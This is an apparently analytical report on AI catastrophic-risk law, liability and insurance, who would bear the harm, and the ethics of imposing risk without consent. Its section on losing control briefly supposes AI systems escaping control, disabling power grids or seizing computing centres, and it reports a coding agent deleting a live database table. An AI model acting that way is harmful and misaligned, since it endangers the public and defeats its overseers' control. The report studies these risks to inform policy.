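If an AI agent acting without human oversight tricked two million poor families out of $400 each, the total of $800 million would be too small to meet California's definition, which requires more than $1 billion. At $600 each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a court might still decide that two million separate thefts were not a "single incident". An explosion that destroyed a $1.1 billion factory would clearly be one incident, though an insured owner could bear that loss more easily than families with no savings could bear theirs.

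The same problem arises with deaths. If ten separate cyberattacks on rural hospitals killed six patients each, 60 people would die, but no single incident would pass the threshold. Counting people at least treats rich and poor alike, unlike counting dollars. Some serious losses, such as months of missed school or an illness that causes no serious injury, count toward neither total.

A law about catastrophes needs some threshold, and other laws already deal with fraud and unsafe hospitals. A fixed number is also easier to apply than a judgment about who can least afford a loss. But small losses are often the hardest to recover. A family is unlikely to hire a lawyer over $400, and even a successful class action may come too late to pay that month's rent.

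The thresholds have more serious effects if they limit what a government can do. In October, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) described a confidential draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or badly injuring over 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after AI safety advocates objected that it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

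### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

The most explicit test of acceptable risk is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Safeguards would be adequate if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Independent organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would apply this test to the largest developers. The test resembles Anthropic's societal cost-benefit test, except that the company would not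 be the only one judging whether its safeguards were adequate.

This test limits which harms count but not which benefits do. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so it would exclude the $400 losses in the example above. But if two million users each gained $400 from a model, the resulting $800 million could count in the model's favor. The test also doesn't require that the people who benefit be the same as those at risk, so a model with large benefits for its users could pass even if the whole risk fell on people who had never used it.

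The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not use this exclusion just because a competitor's model already gave the same answers. This would limit how far risk can build up when each developer counts only the risk its model adds to what existing models already pose.

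Three newer proposals have overtaken the July bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on December 4, compares them.

| Proposal | Form in early December 2026 | What would decide whether a model is safe enough | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill in committee | Independent assessors weigh benefits against catastrophic risk | Would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
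| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Independent assessors, with no binding federal safety standards | Leaves them in place |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill that Adam Schiff announced on December 3 | The government must approve a model before its release | Leaves them in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | The government sets standards and places evaluators inside companies | Leaves them in place |

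The last two of the four would take most of the decision about risk away from the developer. A government that set standards or approved releases could also require developers to say who would be exposed, as EU law will require of banks that use AI to score borrowers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states could build on, so a state could add this requirement even if Congress did not. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

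In July, other lawmakers proposed a narrower bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

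### Negligence and strict liability

Fines under these laws punish a developer, but they don't normally compensate victims. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order could owe the government up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Someone whose house burned down in a resulting disaster would usually have to sue for compensation under tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful harm.

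Most such cases would rest on negligence. The victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their loss. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. If a $2 million filter would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 billion disaster, the expected saving is $5 million, so the developer should install it.

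Now suppose the developer installs the filter and takes every other reasonable precaution, but an attacker gets through anyway. The developer was not negligent, so it owes the victims nothing. Negligence law therefore tends to leave residual risk with the people exposed to it.

Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm even if it was not careless. The victim still has to prove that the developer's activity or product caused the harm. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and a related rule to defective products. It is unclear whether they would treat the release of a frontier model as an unusually dangerous activity.

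The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A person who suffers injury or certain kinds of property damage has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, as long as the victim shows that it is likely.

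### Proving that a model caused the harm

Either kind of claim can fail on causation. If an attacker uses several models to plan a cyberattack on a power grid and then deletes the conversations, the victims may not know which models the attacker used, and the developers hold most of the remaining records. Even if investigators identify one model, its developer can argue that the attacker would have succeeded without it, or that the real cause was the attacker's crime.

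In the earlier example, a single trick gets past all five models, so each developer could claim that its own model made no difference because the others would have given the same help. Courts don't always accept this argument, especially when they know which company's product the attacker used. But a low marginal risk might help a company after a disaster as well as before a release.

In 1980 the California Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. The plaintiff's mother had taken a drug during pregnancy that later harmed the plaintiff. Many companies had made identical versions, and the plaintiff could not prove which one had made her mother's pills, so the court allowed her to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Courts have rarely extended this rule to other products. It would also suit AI models less well than identical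 pills, because the models' safeguards differ.

These difficulties affect some victims more than others. A large utility can pay for forensic experts and years of litigation, but a family in another country may have to sue in an American court, in a foreign language, over a model it has never used.

### A $100 billion disaster and a $20 billion developer

Even if the victims overcome all these obstacles and win, the developer may not have enough money to pay them in full. If a developer with $20 billion in assets causes $100 billion of harm, it can pay at most $20 billion. At least $80 billion stays with the victims or taxpayers unless insurers, investors or other companies cover it. Shareholders generally don't have to, because they can lose no more than they invested. The gap would probably be larger in practice, since lenders may have a prior claim on some of the assets.

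Who bears the $80 billion depends partly on who had insurance. Suppose people and businesses with full insurance suffered $60 billion of the damage, while four million households without insurance suffered the other $40 billion. If everyone receives the same share of the developer's assets, the losses divide as follows:

| | Loss | Paid by the developer | Paid by victims' own insurers | Left with victims |
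|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured victims | $60 billion | $12 billion | $48 billion | $0 |
| Uninsured victims | $40 billion | $8 billion | $0 | $32 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $20 billion | $48 billion | $32 billion |

The uninsured households lose an average of $8,000 each, even though the court treated everyone equally. Insurers would spread their $48 billion loss over many customers by raising premiums. A government could compensate the households, but taxpayers would then pay the $32 billion.

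The limit on what a developer can pay also weakens its reason to prevent the disaster. If the disaster has a 1% chance each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is at most $200 million. A safeguard that removes the risk for $500 million a year would be a good investment for society but not for the developer. Strict liability alone does not solve this problem, because the developer still can't lose more than it has.

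### Insurance and its exclusions

A law could require developers to buy liability insurance, so that more money would be available to compensate people who are harmed. Insurers would also have a reason to check developers' safeguards and charge more if they were weak. But insurance works best when insurers have a record of past losses and when different customers' losses happen independently. Frontier AI meets neither condition, and a failure that affected many users of the same model could produce many claims at once.

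Some insurers are already limiting their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Specialist AI cover exists, but its limits are far below $100 billion.

Victims' own insurance policies can have gaps too. After the SARS outbreak, many American property insurers excluded losses from viruses, and during the COVID-19 pandemic most courts upheld those exclusions against businesses that had to close. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks. Some of the insured victims in the table could therefore have no cover for an engineered pandemic or a major cyberattack.

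### How nuclear power pools the cost

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only part of the damage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now provides compensation in two layers. Operators buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors and a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers total roughly $16 billion.

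After a serious accident, operators also give up many of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, the law limits the industry's total liability to the money in the two layers. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised to consider whatever action is needed to compensate the public but has not set money aside for it.

A pool makes payment more certain and gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others operate. But it limits what victims can claim. If a cap of $16 billion applied to the $100 billion AI disaster, victims could claim $4 billion less than the value of the developer's own assets.

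People living near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in the 1970s, when it was $560 million. A federal judge agreed that it was unfair to make the people injured in an accident bear the cost of something that benefited all of society. The Supreme Court reversed in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. The Court considered the guaranteed fund, the waiver of defenses and Congress's promise a reasonable substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, in which victims might have recovered little from a bankrupt company.

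An AI pool would be harder to set up because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. To cover the missing $80 billion, eight other companies would have to pay $10 billion each, more than 60 times the contribution for one reactor. These companies could also face losses at the same time if the same attack worked against all their models. A nuclear accident does most of its damage around a known site, but an AI disaster could harm people in countries that had no part in designing the pool.

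### Bills to expand or limit liability

Two of the 2026 proposals would make it easier for third parties to claim compensation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft published in October, would help third parties sue AI developers whose agents cause harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.

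The main argument for these proposals is that third parties have no contract with the developer and often no way to avoid the risk. The developer chooses the safeguards and earns money from the model, so making it pay for accidents gives it a reason to be careful. Opponents can reply that developers can't foresee everything an agent will do for a customer, and that open-ended liability could drive out smaller companies or delay useful products. Both proposals also seem to fit cases where a model causes harm on its own, such as by breaking into a hospital's computers, better than cases where it helps a person do harm, such as by answering a terrorist's questions, so they might do little for people exposed to that kind of misuse.

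Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in 2025 to limit AI developers' liability. The bill would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclosed information about how they trained their models and designed them to behave, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The shield is meant mainly for errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. Supporters can argue that a doctor who understands a tool's limits is better placed than its developer to protect a particular patient, and that clear rules encourage companies to disclose more.

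But a patient gains little from disclosure if the doctor's insurance doesn't cover the loss and the patient can no longer sue the developer. The Price-Anderson Act also limited what victims could claim from an industry, but it required the industry to provide a fund in exchange.

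## Who would probably be harmed if the accepted risks came about?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to ask experts who would be harmed, with ratings from 272 AI experts in 37 countries. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but they were not asked which members of the public were most vulnerable. Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from pandemics, cyberattacks and disasters that did not involve AI.

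### What the experts rated

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and scams to weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts gave detailed ratings only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

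For each risk, they rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5 on vulnerability to the risk and on responsibility for addressing it. The types were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialized AI, organizations that deploy AI, infrastructure providers (which supply computing power or data), governance bodies such as regulators, users, and "affected stakeholders" (people whom AI affects even if they don't use it). The median ratings across most risks were as follows.

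| | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4–5 | At most moderate |
| Affected people | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| General-purpose developers | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Infrastructure providers | 2 | Comparatively low |

Infrastructure providers scored higher on vulnerability for a few risks, including cyberattacks and environmental harm. Governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI received the highest ratings for responsibility.

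Saeri and colleagues point out that it is normal for the people most vulnerable to a risk to be different from those responsible for preventing it. For example, passengers are the most vulnerable to a plane crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. In aviation, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible a reason to act, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

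The study contains no ratings by income, country, age or disability, though a few experts raised such differences in comments. One called the global South "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the North, and another expected speakers of languages with little training data to fare worse. The panel was poorly placed to judge these remarks, since 79% of the members whose region is known were from North America or Europe and only two were from Africa.

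The definition of vulnerability also has a problem. It combined exposure with sensitivity (how much an actor would suffer if the harm occurred), and it measured exposure by how much the actor interacts with AI or depends on it. A farmer who never uses AI would therefore have low exposure even to an engineered disease. One expert objected that users were not really exposed to attacks on AI systems, even though they suffered most of the consequences.

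The panel's average estimate was a 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks over five years if organizations carried on as they were. More than $100 billion in damage was enough to count as a catastrophe, so this is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. The estimate also calls for caution because the experts were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

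### Exposure, susceptibility and recovery

A better description would separate the chance that the hazard reaches someone (exposure), how badly it harms them if it does (susceptibility), and how well they can get back to something like their previous life (capacity to recover).

Imagine a disease reaches two towns of 100,000 people each. In the first, 20% of people catch it and 0.5% of those infected die. The second has crowded housing and a hospital that runs short of oxygen, so 40% catch it and 1% of those infected die.

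| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance of death if infected | 0.5% | 1% |
| Deaths | 100 | 400 |

Exposure and susceptibility each differ by a factor of two, but the death toll differs by a factor of four. The table leaves out recovery. If a pension supports a bereaved family in the first town, while children in the second leave school to earn money, the gap in harm is wider than the gap in deaths.

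### COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza

COVID-19 killed older people far more often than younger ones. Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that an infected 25-year-old had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, compared with roughly 1 in 7 for an 85-year-old. Levin and a larger group later found that infected people in developing countries were about twice as likely to die as infected people of the same age in high-income countries. Older people in developing countries were also about as likely as younger ones to catch the virus, which suggests that their societies had little ability to shield them.

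National death rates can hide this. In the same study, similar shares of infected people died in rich and poor countries, because poor countries have younger populations. A risk assessment based only on overall deaths per infection would miss how much more likely an infected 70-year-old was to die in a poor country than in a rich one.

The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died worldwide in 2020 and 2021 than expected. Lower-middle-income countries, with a little over 40% of the world's people, had 53% of these excess deaths. High-income countries had 15%, close to their share of the population. Low-income countries had only 4%, partly because their populations are young, but this figure is particularly uncertain because their death records are weak.

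Differences within countries were large too. In England, disabled people made up about 17% of the population that the Office for National Statistics studied but nearly 60% of those who died with COVID-19 between January and November 2020. Much of this difference was due to age. Among people of the same age, those whose disabilities limited their daily lives a lot still died at more than three times the rate of nondisabled people. Most of the remaining gap disappeared once the statisticians accounted for existing illnesses, care homes, poverty and other circumstances. The deaths were still unequal, but a planner could have used these factors to find many of the people in greatest danger in advance.

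People's jobs affected their exposure to COVID-19. Chen and colleagues found that deaths among working-age adults in California between March and October 2020 were 22% higher than expected overall, and 39% higher among food and agricultural workers, who could rarely do their jobs from home.

Vaccines then reached richer countries sooner. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with roughly one in ten in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries in the first year of vaccination if each country had met the international target of vaccinating 20% of its people.

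Death rates in the 1918 influenza were even more unequal between places. Murray, Lopez and colleagues estimated excess mortality from death records and found that it varied more than thirtyfold, from about 0.2% of the population in Denmark to nearly 8% in one part of India. Income explained a large part of the variation. They calculated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. This estimate assumes income would protect people as much as it did in 1918.

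COVID-19 casts doubt on that assumption. High-income countries had 15% of the excess deaths, well above the 4% that Murray and colleagues projected for the developed world in an influenza pandemic. A disease that mostly kills old people does more damage in countries with many old people, even rich ones. Poverty still made each infection more dangerous, but it did not determine where most people died.

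Government decisions also affected how many people died. Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people in 1918 after a ship brought influenza from New Zealand. Nearby American Samoa kept infected ships out and recorded no influenza deaths.

### How an engineered outbreak could differ

None of these figures come from an outbreak that AI helped to cause. The evidence about AI concerns attackers much more than victims. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) lists the biological thresholds of six companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, all of which describe how much a model would help someone make or use a weapon. Most specify the attacker's training, but none identify who would be exposed. The brief also warns that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

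A deliberate release of a pathogen could start almost anywhere. Natural outbreaks often begin where people live close to infected animals, but an attacker could choose a parliament, an airport or a religious gathering. The first victims could therefore be relatively wealthy people in a major city. They might also be bystanders. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. None of the people named on the recovered envelopes died, but five other people did, including two postal workers and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

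The people most susceptible could also differ from those most susceptible to COVID-19. The 1918 virus was unusually deadly for adults between about 20 and 40, perhaps because many older people had some immunity from earlier strains. Most people under 45 have never been vaccinated against smallpox, because countries had stopped routine vaccination by the early 1980s. Older people might still have some protection, so a weapon based on smallpox could reverse the age pattern of COVID-19. An attacker might also choose or modify a pathogen so that existing vaccines and drugs worked poorly.

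If no treatment existed, rich countries would at first lose one of their advantages. They would probably regain it once someone developed a vaccine, because they could buy the first doses. They would still have more hospital beds and more people who could stay home without losing their income. Differences in recovery are therefore the easiest part of this risk to predict, and exposure is the hardest. A biological agent that doesn't spread between people, such as anthrax, would harm a much smaller group near the release site, and national income might make little difference to who was in it.

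### Attacks on hospitals and small organizations

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay measured how such attacks affected patients in American hospitals, though the attacks they studied did not depend on frontier AI. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay. Among those already in a hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died. The researchers estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the total across all ages would be higher.

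These patients were highly vulnerable because they were already ill and could not easily move elsewhere. But an attack can also put people at risk when their own hospital is not hit. When ransomware hit a San Diego health system in 2021, Dameff and colleagues studied two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35%, the median wait grew from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled. A town with one hospital would have no other hospital nearby to take its patients.

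An attack can also cause widespread disruption without a measurable rise in deaths. According to the National Audit Office, the WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. A later study by Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in mortality. The infected trusts had not installed an update that Microsoft released two months before the attack, or were running software too old for normal support.

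Larger organizations are more exposed to cyberattacks but recover from them more easily. In the British government's 2025 survey, 74% of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 43% of businesses overall. Large companies are more attractive targets and are probably better at noticing attacks. Small organizations have less money to keep them going afterwards. In 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the American health system, stopped payments to many doctors. The American Medical Association then informally surveyed doctors' practices, most with ten or fewer physicians, and found that 80% had lost revenue from unpaid claims and 55% had used the owners' personal money to cover expenses.

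Broad categories can hide small organizations whose failure would be serious. The experts in the Delphi study gave fairly low vulnerability scores to a sector that combined restaurants and hotels with civic and religious groups. One expert objected that this sector included charities, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross. The attack compromised data on more than 515,000 people who had no control over its security, including missing persons and people separated from their families by war or migration.

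### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI's part is clearer in a case from October 2026. On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. A developer had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew a practical way to exploit it then, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) reports that Calif's team had used AI in its work.

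The maintainers had limited resources. The Foundation blames the long delay partly on a small team that struggled to agree on a fix. AI-assisted research has also brought the team more reports, and since July the team had worked through more than 100 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project has one full-time staff member.

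Whittaker describes a plan to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before the public release. This was a sensible way to protect the most sites quickly, but everyone else had to wait for the announcement. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) recounts how operators spent that day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked.

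Many servers could not get an official fix. The maintainers fixed PHP 8.2 and later, but 8.1 and older versions receive no official release, as Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* confirms. The security company Modat scanned the internet the day before the fixes came out and counted 4.4 million PHP services. About 79% of those with a known version ran an unsupported one, according to its *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). Blanco's *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (2026) reports a count from another search engine a week after the release. It found 2.65 million servers still displaying version 7.4, more than three times as many as displayed version 8.2.

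These figures count servers, so they don't show how many belong to clinics, charities or large companies. Some owners may have received a fix from another supplier or upgraded to a newer version, although upgrading can break an old website whose original developer is no longer available.

Whether an organization was protected depended more on who was responsible for its servers than on its size. A bakery whose website is run by a large hosting company may have received the fix without doing anything, while a medium-sized hospital that runs its own servers had to act. Drupal's *Critical PHP update on Wednesday, October 21, 2026 (14:00 UTC)* (2026) told users of its website software that they were responsible for the security of their own hosting. An organization with no technical staff may not know what that involves.

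The advice for organizations that could not update was also harder for some to follow. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told them to consider taking their systems offline, as Heaton (2026) describes in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*. A large newspaper might lose a day of advertising, while a small clinic that takes all its bookings online might lose contact with its patients. Amazon had seen an attempted attack on October 17 and advised owners to check for intrusions from that date, not just from the day they updated. That check requires old records and someone who can read them.

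The mass exploitation that many had feared did not happen, at least in October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported a surge of activity soon after the release, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* distinguished confirmed attacks from mass exploitation. On October 30 Whittaker found that distributing fixes early had largely worked, though much of the internet was still vulnerable. He also thought luck had helped, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

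The case is therefore direct evidence that AI can help uncover a danger to millions of servers whose owners differ greatly in their ability to respond. It does not show that AI-assisted attackers harmed poorer or smaller organizations more, so that claim still rests on analogy with ordinary cyberattacks. AI also helped defenders, as the Foundation used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to scan PHP and an OpenAI tool to check reports and exploits.

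### Losing control of AI

If an AI system caused human extinction, everyone would die, as in release C. Neither wealth nor location would protect anyone, so a list of exposed groups would add nothing to a description of the risk, although a child would lose more years of life than a pensioner.

Some losses of control would be partial. An AI system might disable power grids, take over computing centers or cause a war before people stopped it. Several experts in the Delphi study expected smaller failures in the next few years. One described a social media story about a coding agent that had deleted a table from a live database, and warned that the same mistake with an aviation agency's passenger records could cause mayhem. Others expected many specialized agents to interact in ways nobody had planned. These are informed opinions. No large disaster of this kind has happened, so there are no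 data on who would survive one.

A long failure of basic services is the nearest analogy for some of these scenarios. Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and some households had no electricity for most of a year. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues estimated that the island had 2,975 more deaths than expected by the following February. In the poorest municipalities, the risk of death was 45% higher than it would have been without the storm. The risk was still elevated there, and among men over 65, when the study ended. If a rogue AI system shut down a grid for months, people who needed refrigerated medicine or powered medical equipment would probably suffer in a similar way.

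Poverty would not always make things worse. A family that grows its own food and cooks with wood depends less on computer networks than a family on the twentieth floor of an apartment building. Remote places might also do well. Boyd and Wilson compared islands as refuges from disasters that block sunlight, such as a nuclear winter, and ranked Australia and New Zealand highly because they could still produce plenty of food. This might also help if an AI system triggered a nuclear war elsewhere. But a hostile system that was still operating could pursue people to a remote island, so remoteness might protect them only if somebody had stopped the system or it had no reason to go there.

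People could also lose control gradually. Saeri and colleagues cite the argument that governments and companies have to take ordinary people into account partly because they need people's work and consent. If AI replaced most of that work, strikes and consumer choices would have much less influence. Workers with no savings would probably feel this before people who owned shares in AI companies, though the owners might later lose control too. There is little direct evidence for this path, although the experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to concentrated power.

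One expert observed that even AI developers' own employees are each threatened by the recklessness of the others. The expert also noted that developers would escape liability if they caused extinction, but could earn trillions of dollars if AI automated the economy. An employee may be as exposed to the worst outcome as everyone else and still have much more to gain from the project.

### Who stands to gain

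The people who would fare worst in a disaster may also need AI most. In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health tested an AI assistant that warned clinicians of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients who can see a specialist would probably gain less from such an assistant. However, the study did not find a statistically significant improvement in how patients felt afterwards, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

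Evidence from education is similar. A randomized trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant that suggests questions and explanations to human tutors, covered 900 tutors and 1,800 American students from underserved communities. Wang and colleagues found that students whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Students with lower-rated tutors benefited most, with a gain of 9 points.

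In Nigeria, a World Bank trial gave secondary school students six weeks of after-school English lessons with an AI tutor. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional time. Girls gained more than boys. Students who started with higher marks also gained more than those who were behind, so help for a disadvantaged school may not reach its most disadvantaged students first.

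Unequal internet access limits these benefits further. In 2024, 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 27% in low-income countries, according to the International Telecommunication Union. People in a village with no connection could not use an AI tutor, but they could still catch an engineered virus. However, delaying access to AI can also harm people. If a developer restricted a model to selected organizations because of the danger of misuse, a clinic in Nairobi that was not on the list would lose the extra check on its diagnoses.

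## When is it permissible to put people at risk without their consent?

A farmer in a village with no internet connection could catch an engineered virus, but no AI developer has asked the farmer to accept that risk. Airlines don't ask the people who live under flight paths either. Most philosophers who write about risk agree that people may sometimes endanger others without asking, because ordinary life would otherwise be impossible. They disagree about when, and their theories lead to quite different conclusions about the hypothetical releases A, B and C, each of which would kill 10 people a year on average.

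### Between paralysis and sacrifice

If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk by other people, nobody could drive through a town without the consent of everyone who lived there. Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm could still violate the rights of the person who might suffer it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) recounts.

Sune Holm examines two replies in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016). One is to set a threshold, so that only larger risks violate anyone's rights. But Nozick pointed out that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though the loss is tiny, so it is hard to explain why tiny risks should be exempt. The other is to deny that rights are absolute. People could then sometimes infringe them, perhaps only if they pay compensation.

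Adding up everyone's gains and losses avoids paralysis but permits too much. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* observes that a large enough advantage to one person can then always justify a disadvantage to another. Suppose a planner must expose either one person to a 90% risk of death or 100 people to a 1% risk each. The first option causes 0.9 expected deaths and the second causes 1, so a planner who looks only at the total must expose the one person to the 90% risk.

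Totals also leave out how a risk came about. Throwing a brick off a tall building at someone seems morally different from throwing it without checking whether anyone is below, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that calculating probabilities does not capture the difference. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is like the person who aims the brick, while a developer that releases the model without proper tests is more like the person who doesn't check.

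### Asking for consent

Consent would settle whether a risk is permissible if the people exposed to it could give it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so the family refuses. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-upcoming decision about whether to release GPT-5. In that case, nobody could reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe, far more was at stake, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people who might be affected.

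Häggström cites Hansson's view that anything less than a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. But if everyone had that right, a single objector could stop any technology that affected the whole population. Häggström therefore looks to collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it. In 2025 he found no sign of either condition.

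Collective consent suits some risks better than others. In release C, which has a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing all 100 million people, voters who approve would face the same danger as voters who object. In release B, one million people bear the whole risk, so the 99 million who bear none could easily outvote them. An election in one country also can't provide consent for people in other countries who might catch the same virus.

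Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they did not know who they were going to be. John Harsanyi assumed that they would know how many people occupied each position in society and would consider themselves equally likely to be any of those people. They would then put their risk of death at 1 in 10 million for each of the three releases. John Rawls assumed that they would know nothing about these probabilities and would make the worst position as good as possible. This would probably count against release B, where the worst position is the most dangerous of the three.

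According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither thought experiment is likely to help with real risks, because real people know something about their position. Someone in a town with an outdated water plant might reasonably ask why a choice made without that knowledge should bind them.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's encyclopedia entry starts from each person's right not to have others put their health or property at risk. Other considerations can override this right, and the problem is to say when. Part of the answer is exchange. A person is allowed to drive past a neighbor's house, which puts the neighbor in some danger, because the neighbor is allowed to do the same. The things exchanged don't have to match, since a person who never drives may still depend on ambulances and delivery vans.

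Hansson considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Such a system might also have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

This is stricter than a cost-benefit test, because gains to other people are not enough. In release B, even an enormous benefit to the 99 million would not justify the danger to the other million unless that million also gained from the arrangement. The developer might meet this condition by paying for new control software at the water plants that serve the million.

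How strict this test is depends on what counts as the system. If a developer can count all of modern technology, almost any new risk would pass, because nearly everyone has gained from vaccines and electric light. If each new risk must by itself benefit everyone exposed to it, one person who would not benefit from a railway could block it. A sensible middle course would be to consider the practice of releasing frontier models under a given set of rules, including all its risks and benefits over the years. The farmer could then ask whether that practice was likely to do the village more good than harm.

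### Seven questions about a model release

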